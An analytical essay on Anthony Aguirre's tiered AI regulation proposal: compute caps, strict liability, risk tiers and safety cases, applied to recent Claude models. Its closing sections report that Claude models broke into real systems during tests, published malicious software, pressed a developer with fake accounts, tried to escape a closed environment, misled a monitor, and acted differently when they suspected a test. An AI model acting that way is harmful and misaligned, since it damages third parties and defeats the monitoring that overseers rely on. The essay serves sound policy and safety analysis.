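# The tiered safety and security rules for AI proposed in Anthony Aguirre's "Keep the Future Human"

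## The essay and the place of the tiers in its plan

*Keep the Future Human* is an essay on AI policy that Anthony Aguirre published in March 2025. Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He was then executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from new technologies since 2014, and is now its president and chief executive. The essay argues that humanity should not build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent, or the superintelligence he expects to follow soon after. He thinks people could not reliably control such systems, and that the systems would displace people from work and decisions. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which may be very capable but stays under human control. Aguirre writes in the essay's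 *Acknowledgements* (2025) that it reflects his own opinions and is not an official position of the institute, though he calls the two compatible.

The practical plan is in the eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, and in the appendixes. Aguirre begins by separating what governments must prohibit from what they must manage. Prohibiting superintelligence requires a crisp definition and an international agreement, because a developer can escape a local ban by moving. Powerful general systems already exist, with many grey areas among them, and managing them requires institutions that can judge individual cases. The plan has four measures: compute accounting, compute caps, enhanced liability and tiered safety regulation. The caps, which rely on the accounting, are meant to prevent superintelligence. Liability and the tiers cover AGI and systems close to it.

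### The four measures

"Compute" means computation treated as a countable resource. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. For the first measure, Aguirre wants a standards body (the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States, then its international counterparts) to write a technical standard for counting the computation used to train a model and the rate at which the model runs. Developers would report both figures to a regulator for every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. The second threshold is very roughly the speed of a cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Good-faith quarterly estimates would be enough at first, but developers would later have to provide more, up to cryptographically attested totals attached to each output of a model. Regulators need these numbers to enforce a cap, and developers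 of smaller models can use them to avoid the heavier liability in the third measure.

The caps start at 10^27 FLOP for the total computation behind any model output and 10^20 FLOP/s for the rate at which a system computes. No trained model had reached the first cap when Aguirre wrote. He concedes that computation is a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and risk, but inspectors can measure it.

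He also thinks the caps are enforceable, because so few companies are involved in making the necessary chips. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them. Manufacturers can build security features into the hardware so that a chip performs only a set amount of computation before it needs fresh permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold it. The governor can turn the model off by withholding permission.

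*Keep the Future Human* gives an example of how governments might introduce the caps. The US executive branch first asks companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, it requires them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP and requires chip makers to add the permission system to large clusters. The United States, China and the other countries that host advanced chip manufacturing then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The limits its members agree on become legally binding in each signatory country. The agency can lower them as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers can offer something like provable safety.

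Aguirre admits that caps have two weaknesses, which is why his plan goes beyond them. First, a cap becomes less effective as the computation needed for a given performance falls. He cites research finding that in image recognition this requirement fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, a rate that amounts to a tenfold drop in about two and a half years. He accepts that a limit would not stay useful for very long if the most capable systems followed the same trend. Second, a cap loose enough to let today's industry continue is unlikely to prevent an AGI capable of serious harm. To address that risk, he turns to liability law and then to regulation.

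Under fault-based liability, a person harmed by a product generally has to show that somebody was at fault. Strict liability makes the developer liable even if nobody was. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities and, Aguirre notes, to wild animals. He wants legislation to extend it to the creation and operation of highly autonomous, general and capable AI. Liability would also be joint and several, so all the parties responsible for a system would be liable and would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst cases, and judges would have explicit grounds to halt dangerous training or operation.

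Aguirre argues that the ordinary rules should not be left in place because fault will be hard to trace. Nobody fully understands how these systems work, many firms may have contributed to a single system, and a lawsuit can take years and end in a fine that barely affects a large company.

A developer can get back to fault-based liability through a safe harbour, a condition that restores the ordinary rule once the developer meets it. The essay offers five:

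- The model uses little compute. The threshold would sit at least ten times below the caps, so at 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s or lower.
- The system is weak, meaning roughly that it performs below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- The system is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited range of tasks.
- The system is passive, and can do very little in many steps without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
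- The developer can guarantee that the system is safe, secure and controllable, either by proof or through a risk analysis that puts the expected harm at a negligible level.

A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would therefore stay under its existing regulation and would not face the enhanced liability. The same is true of a capable general system that cannot act on its own.

The fourth measure is safety regulation, which includes the tiers. Aguirre calls for a regulator, probably a new agency, and a common framework for assessing risk. Developers would submit safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The regulator would grant licences based on these cases and on independent audits, and developers could not train or release a system without a licence. The requirements would range from simple notification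 for the least risky systems to quantitative guarantees before development for the most risky. Aguirre compares this to aviation and medicines, where agencies approve a product before the public is exposed to it.

### Why liability comes first

*Keep the Future Human* acknowledges that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm, because it works by deterrence and courts can award damages only after the harm is done. Aguirre would still introduce liability before regulation, because regulation is slow. The EU AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force. He also argues that companies that profess to favour reasonable rules tend to oppose any particular rule, and cites SB 1047, a California bill that he considers quite light and that most AI companies opposed in public or in private.

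Liability rules can take effect faster because AI developers are already liable for the damage they cause. A legislature would only have to specify which systems the stricter rule covers, and the detailed standards could follow over time. Meanwhile, the people who run AI companies would bear the risk of AGI themselves. Aguirre expects, or at least hopes, that they would then wait to build it until they could make it trustworthy and controllable.

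Once regulation takes effect, compliance with it becomes the safe harbour. A developer who satisfies the regulator returns to ordinary liability, and the earlier safe harbours for weak, narrow and passive systems become lighter sets of rules. This transition is possible because both regimes are based on intelligence, generality and autonomy. Weak, narrow and passive systems lack these properties respectively, so a system that qualifies for one of the safe harbours today would fall below the AGI tier later.

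The stopgap is less immediate than Aguirre suggests, because it needs a statute and a competent reviewer from the start. Four of the five safe harbours require a safety case approved by an agency or by an auditor with an agency's credentials. The exception is the compute safe harbour, which requires only credible estimates from the developer but is by definition unavailable for the largest models. Aguirre leaves it to consortia of companies, working with non-profit groups and government agencies, to settle what "weak" or "narrow" means and how courts should treat a developer who never claimed a safe harbour.

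### The five tiers

The tier table is in the last appendix of *Keep the Future Human*. A system's tier depends on how many of the three properties it has in strong form. Roughly, a system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks without much supervision, strong generality if it can handle a wide range of tasks, including ones outside its training, and strong intelligence if it performs at the level of human experts. Placement in the top tier also depends on compute. In the table, "training" means producing a model, "inference" means running the finished model, and "deployment" means releasing it for use.

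| Risk tier | What places a system there | Required for training | Required for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of the three | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use; may include a safety case approved by the national authorities wherever people can use the model |
| RT-2 | Strong in two of the three | Registration with the national authority that has jurisdiction over the developer | A safety case showing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level, plus independent safety audits that include red-teaming, with approval by the national authorities wherever people can use the model |
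| RT-3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Advance approval of a safety and security plan by the developer's national authority | A safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level and that the system meets set specifications, among them cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
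| RT-4 | Also exceeds 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in inference | Banned until an international agreement lifts the compute cap | Banned until an international agreement lifts the compute cap |

Red-teaming is testing by people who try to make the system fail or misbehave. RT-2 calls for both black-box red-teaming, in which testers see only the system's inputs and outputs, and white-box red-teaming, in which they can also examine the model's internals.

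The country with jurisdiction over the developer applies the training requirements, and every country where people can use the model applies the release requirements. A company might therefore train an RT-2 system after only registering it, and then find that some governments refuse to allow its release. Registration notifies the home authority of a training run, but the authority has no power to forbid the run until RT-3.

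RT-3 is also slightly at odds with the essay's headline proposal. Aguirre presents the four measures as a way to maintain a "prohibition on full AGI and superintelligence", yet the table bans outright only systems that exceed a compute cap. An AGI below the caps would be lawful if its developer could get a plan approved and then make the required safety case. How well the tiers prevent AGI therefore depends on how hard that case is to make and how strictly a national authority judges it.

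### From compute limits to tiers

The tiers were a late addition to the essay. The draft that Aguirre (2023) first posted in November 2023 based its plan for stopping superhuman AI on compute limits, and left the figures open as N and M. A September 2024 revision set them at 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP/s for inference, but its plan still had no tiers. Both drafts mention a regime based on risk or capability only as something governments might need if better algorithms made compute limits irrelevant. The published essay raised the training limit tenfold and the inference limit ten-thousandfold. These higher limits fit the caps' narrower role in the published plan, which uses them as a backstop against superintelligence and relies on liability and the tiers to handle AGI.

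The Future of Life Institute published the first tier table on 6 February 2025, in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*. That paper proposed the same five tiers as the essay, with the same count of strong properties from zero to three and the same compute limits at the top. It likened them to the five-tier US classification of drugs and to the AI Safety Levels in the AI company Anthropic's safety policy. The essay, published about a month later, kept the structure, slightly widened the test for autonomy, and rewrote what developers must show before release. Most visibly, it replaced the institute's requirement for formal mathematical verification of AGI with a safety case.

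Neither Aguirre nor the institute appears to have revised the table between then and December 2026. In a September 2026 statement, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre called for licensing before both development and release, liability that includes criminal liability for executives, and a halt to recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly improving itself). He did not mention tiers.

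## Deciding which tier a system belongs to

A regulator applying Aguirre's table would rate a system strong or weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and then compare the computation behind it with the caps. The last appendix of *Keep the Future Human* defines each property in a sentence and gives a few examples.

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. It also qualifies if someone could easily make it do so. Aguirre's examples are self-driving cars, robots and financial trading bots. Image classifiers and GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, do not qualify.

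A system has strong generality if it applies to a wide range of tasks, succeeds at tasks it was not specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 meets this definition, as does MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari games without knowing the rules in advance. The definition excludes self-driving cars, image generators and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

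A system has strong intelligence if it performs as well as a human expert on the tasks it does best. A general system has to reach that level across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in late 2024, meet this standard, but GPT-4 and Apple's assistant Siri do not.

The number of strong ratings determines the tier. Aguirre does not rate every example on every property, so some entries below are inferences from his definitions.

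| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak (inferred) | Weak | Strong | RT-1 |
| GPT-4 | Weak | Strong | Weak | RT-1 |
| Self-driving car | Strong | Weak | Not rated | RT-1 or RT-2 |
| o3 | Weak (inferred) | Strong (inferred) | Strong | RT-2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Strong (inferred) | Strong (inferred) | Strong (inferred) | RT-3, or RT-4 if over a compute cap |

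AlphaFold and GPT-4 are in the same tier, AlphaFold because it is expert at one thing and GPT-4 because it can do many things, though only at a mediocre level. Aguirre lists o3 only under intelligence, but o3 takes on the same wide range of questions as GPT-4, so it is hard to call narrow. If o3 only answers questions that people ask it, it has two strong properties, intelligence and generality, and belongs in RT-2.

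A self-driving car could belong to RT-1 or RT-2. Aguirre treats it as autonomous but narrow, which suggests RT-1. But his intelligence test covers only what a narrow system does best, and a car that drives as well as a professional driver passes it. On that reading, the car belongs in RT-2, and so does any trading bot that matches a good trader.

### Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. It is clearly general, since people use it for programming, finance and science. On its intelligence, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in pre-release testing the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

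The best evidence on autonomy comes from an earlier model in the same line, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, found that the model could work for "at least" 16 hours. METR could not measure much beyond that without new tasks. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch and helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would not have been feasible otherwise.

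Fable 5.2 is strong in all three properties, so it is AGI in the essay's sense and belongs in at least RT-3. A developer could argue for a lower tier because METR tested an older model and a few chosen successes do not show expert performance across the board, but this argument is weak under Aguirre's tests. He requires expert performance on a broad range of tasks, not all or even most, and he had already rated o3 strong. The autonomy test has no minimum success rate. A model that can work for 16 hours can plainly perform many-step tasks, and there is no reason to think that its successor is less able.

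Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 belong in the same tier because they are the same underlying model. Fable has extra protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but none of the three tests depends on them. Aguirre also wants regulators to assume that people will remove any guardrails they can from widely available models.

### Cases that the count handles badly

A system that matched expert virologists but could do nothing else and never acted on its own would have one strong property. It would fall in RT-1 with AlphaFold, and its developer could train it without telling anyone. In a note to the eighth chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre concedes that such a system "should probably go in a higher tier", because some uses are risky enough to deserve more scrutiny. The table has no rule that would move it there. A regulator would have to list the dangerous fields and decide how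 many tiers to raise a system for expertise in one of them.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses a method that would catch the virology system. Organisations use the framework to grade their own AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, data sensitivity and whether the agent's actions are reversible. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three tiers, whatever its other scores. One example, a tool that advises human decision-makers, averages only 1.42 but falls in the highest tier because it may handle regulated data.

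The drawback of this rule is that it puts many systems in the top tier. Of the seven kinds of agent that Liu and colleagues score as examples, four fall in the highest tier and none in the lowest. Aguirre counts how many of the three properties a system has because he thinks the most acute risks come from combining all three. That seems the better starting point for general systems. A regulator could keep his count and add an override for a few fields such as virology.

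Tools cause a different problem, because a model's autonomy depends partly on the software around it. The same model might only answer questions in a chat window but complete long tasks alone once someone connects it to a web browser and lets it run in a loop. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) describes some agents in which a language model does the planning and others in which a separate controller splits up the task and gives the model the pieces.

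Aguirre deals with this through the phrase "can easily be made to", which means a model is rated at its most autonomous, so a developer cannot get a lower tier by selling it without tools. But he does not define "easily". GPT-4's failure of the test suggests that adding tools is not enough if the resulting agent cannot finish long tasks. A regulator could apply the phrase by testing each model with the best tools available at the time, though the result may change as tools improve. Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change, and Aguirre's table would need a similar rule.

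The scheme would also need a way to classify models that do not exist yet. Registration in RT-2 and approval in RT-3 both come before training, when nobody can test the model, so the developer has to forecast its properties. This is easy for the successor to Fable 5.2, which will presumably also be in RT-3, but much harder for a company's first large model or one trained with a new method.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

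All three properties come in degrees, and a yes-or-no rating doesn't show where the line is. Liu and colleagues borrow a five-level scale of autonomy. At level 1 the user directs every action, and at level 2 the user and the agent plan and act together. At level 3 the agent leads but consults the user. At level 4 it asks only for approval in specified risky situations, and at level 5 the user can only watch. "Without significant human oversight" certainly describes level 5 and might describe level 4. If it does describe level 4, a general, expert-level agent that asks permission before risky steps counts as AGI; otherwise it does not.

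Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes replacing the judgement with a numerical limit on how many actions an agent may take in a row before a human steps in. A developer would submit to a regulator the list of actions the agent may take alone, the maximum length of a sequence, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The regulator could then raise the limit gradually, allowing sequences of T actions if experience shows that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk.

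The count could cover only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software, and ignore the words a model generates while reasoning. When several agents work together, the limit would apply to their connected actions as a whole. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

This is more precise than Aguirre's test, but it limits what an agent may do, whereas Aguirre asks what the agent could do. A limit on consecutive actions makes sense as a condition of release. It is little help in deciding whether a model is safe to train, and a thief who copied the model could ignore it. Extending the limit gradually also assumes that longer sequences will resemble shorter ones. Osogami warns elsewhere in the paper that an agent may recognise a test, or behave harmlessly until a date it has chosen in advance. A long record of safe behaviour would be weak evidence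 that such an agent is safe.

### The compute trigger

RT-4 is the only tier with a numerical test. The essay's first appendix, *Compute accounting technical details*, defines training compute as all the computation that could have affected the finished model. That includes preparing the data, training, fine-tuning and the work of any other AI model whose output was used. The count goes back through earlier models to the last point where a human significantly changed the input. It excludes trial models that people choose to discard.

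The way compute is counted matters most for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^26 FLOP on a large model and 3 × 10^26 on a smaller one that learns from it. Each run is below the cap of 10^27. But the smaller model's total includes the compute used to train the larger one, so it comes to 1.1 × 10^27, which exceeds the cap.

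The rule stops a developer from getting around the cap by splitting the work between models. Under it, a company that trains each model on the output of the last will build up a larger total with every generation, even if no single run is large. The accounting could become difficult in practice because text on the web includes a lot of unedited AI output, and on a strict reading a new model trained on that text would inherit some compute from every system that wrote part of it.

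The other cap limits how fast a system runs. At Aguirre's rate of about 1,000 H100 chips for 10^18 FLOP/s, the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s equals about 100,000 of them. At that speed, reaching the training cap takes

10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP/s = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

Real training runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of full speed, the same run would take about 290 days.

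The number of chips needed to reach the cap also depends on what counts as an operation. Chips work faster when they use less precise numbers. The LessWrong page *my picture of the present in ai* estimates that an H100 performs 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, twice Aguirre's rough figure. At that speed, about 50,000 chips would reach the cap. Aguirre's accounting does not distinguish between levels of precision, so the standards body would have to.

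Osogami doubts that anyone can reliably measure the computation used to run a model. An agent can store the result of one run and use it in another, and several copies can work on the same problem in parallel. An agent that keeps learning also makes it hard to separate training from running. Aguirre's definition solves part of this problem in theory, because the total for any output includes all the earlier computation that fed into it, but someone would still have to keep track of every stored result.

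The table's definition of RT-4 is ambiguous. It covers "any model that also exceeds" one of the caps, and "also" could mean either that the model must already be in RT-3 or that the cap applies whatever the model's other properties. A weather model that is expert but narrow and passive, and that took more than 10^27 FLOP to train, would be in RT-1 on the first reading and banned on the second. The eighth chapter of *Keep the Future Human* supports the second reading, since it applies the caps to the output of any AI model. A legislature that adopted the tiers without the separate caps would need to fix the wording.

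### Whether the cap still catches the strongest models

Aguirre quotes a 2.5-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed for the same performance. At that rate, about 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be enough in December 2026 to achieve what took 10^27 when he published the essay 21 months earlier. The figure comes from image-recognition systems, and language models may be improving faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text before the later stages of training. The models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs could explain some of this, so it is not a direct measure of better algorithms.

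More direct evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had used less than 10^26 FLOP (a tenth of Aguirre's cap), he said, and many had used considerably less. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

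These figures are not quite comparable with the cap. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), citing a follow-up post, notes that they include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. But *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) describes them as the compute for a single training run. If some of the models learned from a larger one, Aguirre's accounting would give those models a higher total.

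We also can't infer anything about Fable 5.2 from the word "most." Replying to backslashN, the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26. He used 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Fable 5.0 and guessed that Fable 5.2 is the same model with further training. The estimate for Mythos in *my picture of the present in ai* is about 10^27. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also associated leading models with roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). We therefore can't tell from the public evidence whether Fable 5.2 is in RT-3 or RT-4. Aguirre's first measure would require Anthropic to report the number, so a regulator would be able to tell.

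Aguirre responds to the erosion of the cap by saying that it can be adjusted and is only a backstop. The second point is persuasive for the tiers, because RT-0 to RT-3 do not depend on compute. A model as capable as Fable 5.2 would be in RT-3 even if it had taken 10^25 FLOP to train.

The liability rules could more easily miss powerful models. Their safe harbour for small models can be set as high as 10^26 FLOP, and most of the year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, might have fallen below that limit. Anthropic could then have avoided strict liability for them without making a safety case, unless their running speed or a larger teacher model disqualified them.

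The international agency could adjust the cap, but it would need to keep doing so. To match a 2.5-fold yearly saving in compute, it would have to cut the cap to 4 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and 1.6 × 10^26 after two. Oversight of chips would remain useful for longer, because a run of 10^26 FLOP still takes 10,000 H100s about 116 days at full speed, and Aguirre's reporting rules start at 1,000 chips. Nesov similarly argued that better methods have lowered the compute needed for a model like Fable 5.0 to about 10^26 FLOP, which is still a lot.

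AI companies have begun to discuss limits based on results instead of compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that they agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, the prediction error that Cotra and colleagues examined. Such a limit would tighten automatically as algorithms improved. Kaplan welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A developer could make a model much more capable at that stage without getting closer to the limit.

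## What a developer must show before training and before release

Licensing begins before training. An RT-2 developer must register the run with its national authority, while an RT-3 developer must submit a safety and security plan and wait for approval.

Aguirre writes in a note to the eighth chapter of *Keep the Future Human* that he wants a check this early because a company that has spent heavily on a system will be under great pressure to use it, and because somebody may leak or steal it. He calls building a system first and deciding later whether it is deeply unsafe "a dangerous road". Another note lists designs he would forbid altogether, including systems that replicate and evolve, can improve themselves autonomously, or are meant to escape confinement. An authority could reject a plan on those grounds, but Aguirre does not say what else a plan must contain.

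After training, a developer needs a safety case, independent audits and approval from each country where people could use the model. The table's RT-3 row does not list the audits or who approves the safety case. The RT-2 rules presumably apply there too, since the eighth chapter bases licences on both safety cases and audits.

Aguirre's table has no step after release. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, recommends assessing a system repeatedly, from before training until after release. A licence under Aguirre's scheme would need a similar condition, so that an authority could withdraw the licence when new evidence appeared.

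### What a safety case looks like

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to a safety case. Its section on misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) makes eight main claims. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, which draw on experience with earlier models, work with adversarially designed training, the training these models received, and the results of alignment tests. It treats each argument on its own as a reason to think such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

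Several moderately good arguments can together justify a confident conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. That would weaken both the test results and the reassuring record of earlier models, which comes partly from tests. Finding shared weaknesses like this would be a large part of a reviewer's job.

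### Putting a number on the risk

*Keep the Future Human* defines a guarantee as a numerical probability with a reason to believe it, rather than a word like "unlikely". The Future of Life Institute gives the example of American nuclear power plants, whose operators must show that the yearly risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. The essay gives no equivalent figure for AI, and it does not define "major harm" or specify who would authorise the level of risk. If each national authority set its own limit, a company releasing a model worldwide would have to meet the strictest one.

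Here is how such a bound might work, with invented numbers. Suppose an authority allows a model a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an accident that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer cannot show this by waiting for accidents, because it would need about 30,000 accident-free years to be 95% confident. It divides the path to an accident into steps and estimates each one:

- The chance that the model attempts something this dangerous in a given year is 1 in 50.
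- If it does, the chance that the developer's monitors miss it is 1 in 50.
- If they miss it, the chance that outside defences also fail is 1 in 10.

Multiplying the three gives 1 in 25,000, which is within the limit. But whatever leads the model to attempt the action may also tend to fool the monitors. If they miss half of such attempts, the risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. The second estimate therefore has to describe how monitors perform during a dangerous attempt.

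A limit for each model also doesn't cap the total risk from all models. Twenty models exactly at this limit would together have about a 2% chance of causing at least one such accident in ten years. Caputo and colleagues make the general point that society accepts the risk from all developers at once, while most discussion is about individual companies' procedures. They describe choosing acceptable risk levels as a political question that governments have so far left to the companies, and suggest surveying the people affected as one way to start answering it.

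Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity well suited to numerical estimates. Organisations already report attacks, and minor harms from AI will probably appear before major ones, so forecasters can check their estimates against real incidents. Loss of control is much harder to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so widely. This is a problem for Aguirre's scheme, since loss of control is the main reason it has a separate tier for AGI. For risks that are hard to estimate numerically, Caputo and colleagues would have risk managers describe representative scenarios in advance and treat it as a warning if part of one occurs. An authority could do this for RT-3, but it would then be judging scenarios rather than enforcing a numerical limit.

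Even good measurements of a model's abilities are not enough to estimate its risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses a trial in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 for research exercises, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross Anthropic's next threshold for biological risk, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have. To use such results to set a bound on risk, somebody would also have to estimate how many people want to cause harm, what they can already do and how often they would succeed with the model's help.

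### From proof to safety case

In February 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a table with a different kind of guarantee for each tier. Aguirre changed all three guarantees when he adapted the table for the essay a month later.

| Tier | Required for release, February 2025 | Required for release, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | Qualitative: safety audits by national authorities, including red-teaming | Depends on the risk and the use; may include a safety case |
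| RT-2 | Quantitative: a company assessment that puts the risk of major harm below an authorised level | A safety case with the same kind of bound, plus independent audits that include red-teaming |
| RT-3 | Formal: a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications | A safety case that bounds the risk and covers the specifications |

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. Testing covers only the situations that testers try, whereas a proof covers every situation within its assumptions. That is a strong reason to want a proof for AGI, which the institute expected to be able to deceive people and make long-term plans. Its standard for RT-3 included a proof that the system would never resist being turned off. The institute did not expect anyone to prove this about today's neural networks. It hoped that AI would soon write conventional,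 verifiable programs containing what the networks had learned, and that developers would release those programs instead.

AI has since become very good at writing proofs, as Fable 5.2's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows. But that theorem can be stated in one line that mathematicians all interpret the same way, while "controllable" has no precise, agreed definition. A proof about shutdown would also rest on assumptions about the chips, the operators and anyone the system might persuade to help it. If those assumptions were wrong, the system could escape control even if the proof contained no errors.

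Aguirre still aims for formal proof. He writes in *Keep the Future Human* that it now works for quite short programs and simple properties, and that better proof software could extend it to more complex ones, such as a "wrapper" around an AI system. Wrappers seem the most promising near-term use. A developer might prove that a shutdown mechanism works as designed, then use other evidence to argue that the model cannot get around it.

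Dropping the requirement makes RT-3 much easier to enter. A developer of a large neural network had no realistic way to qualify under the February rules, but under the essay's rules it can qualify with a persuasive argument, and the authority has to accept some remaining risk. The change also let Aguirre add "alignment with human values" to the list of specifications, although it would be extraordinarily hard to state as a theorem. More now depends on the competence and independence of the people who review the case.

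### Whether Claude Fable 5.2 could pass

Fable 5.2 is strong in all three properties, so under the essay's scheme Anthropic would have had to meet the RT-3 requirements before releasing it. Anthropic probably could not have done so, mainly because of the controllability requirement.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which earlier Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. They were told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

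In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic later reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

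Two other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it kept going in most reruns. Anthropic has not yet studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, as closely.

Anthropic also reports that the models kept to their assigned tasks and did not try to hide what they had done. They were running without the cybersecurity filters that Anthropic puts on released models. It says the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely, and that new monitors, which can stop a model mid-task, reliably caught the behaviour.

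Safeguards can fail together, as happened with another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A safety case that multiplied the two failure rates as if they were independent would have badly understated the risk.

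Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a separate test, the rate of attempts to break out of a closed environment fell from 59% for Mythos 5 to zero for Mythos 5.1. The assessment predates Fable 5.2 and doesn't cover it.

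It is hard to know how far to trust the improvement. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the model at the time. It had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they realise they are being tested.

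The problem may be worse for Fable 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. An automated judge found internal signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The forum writer argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how much to discount the results. A regulator would have the same difficulty.

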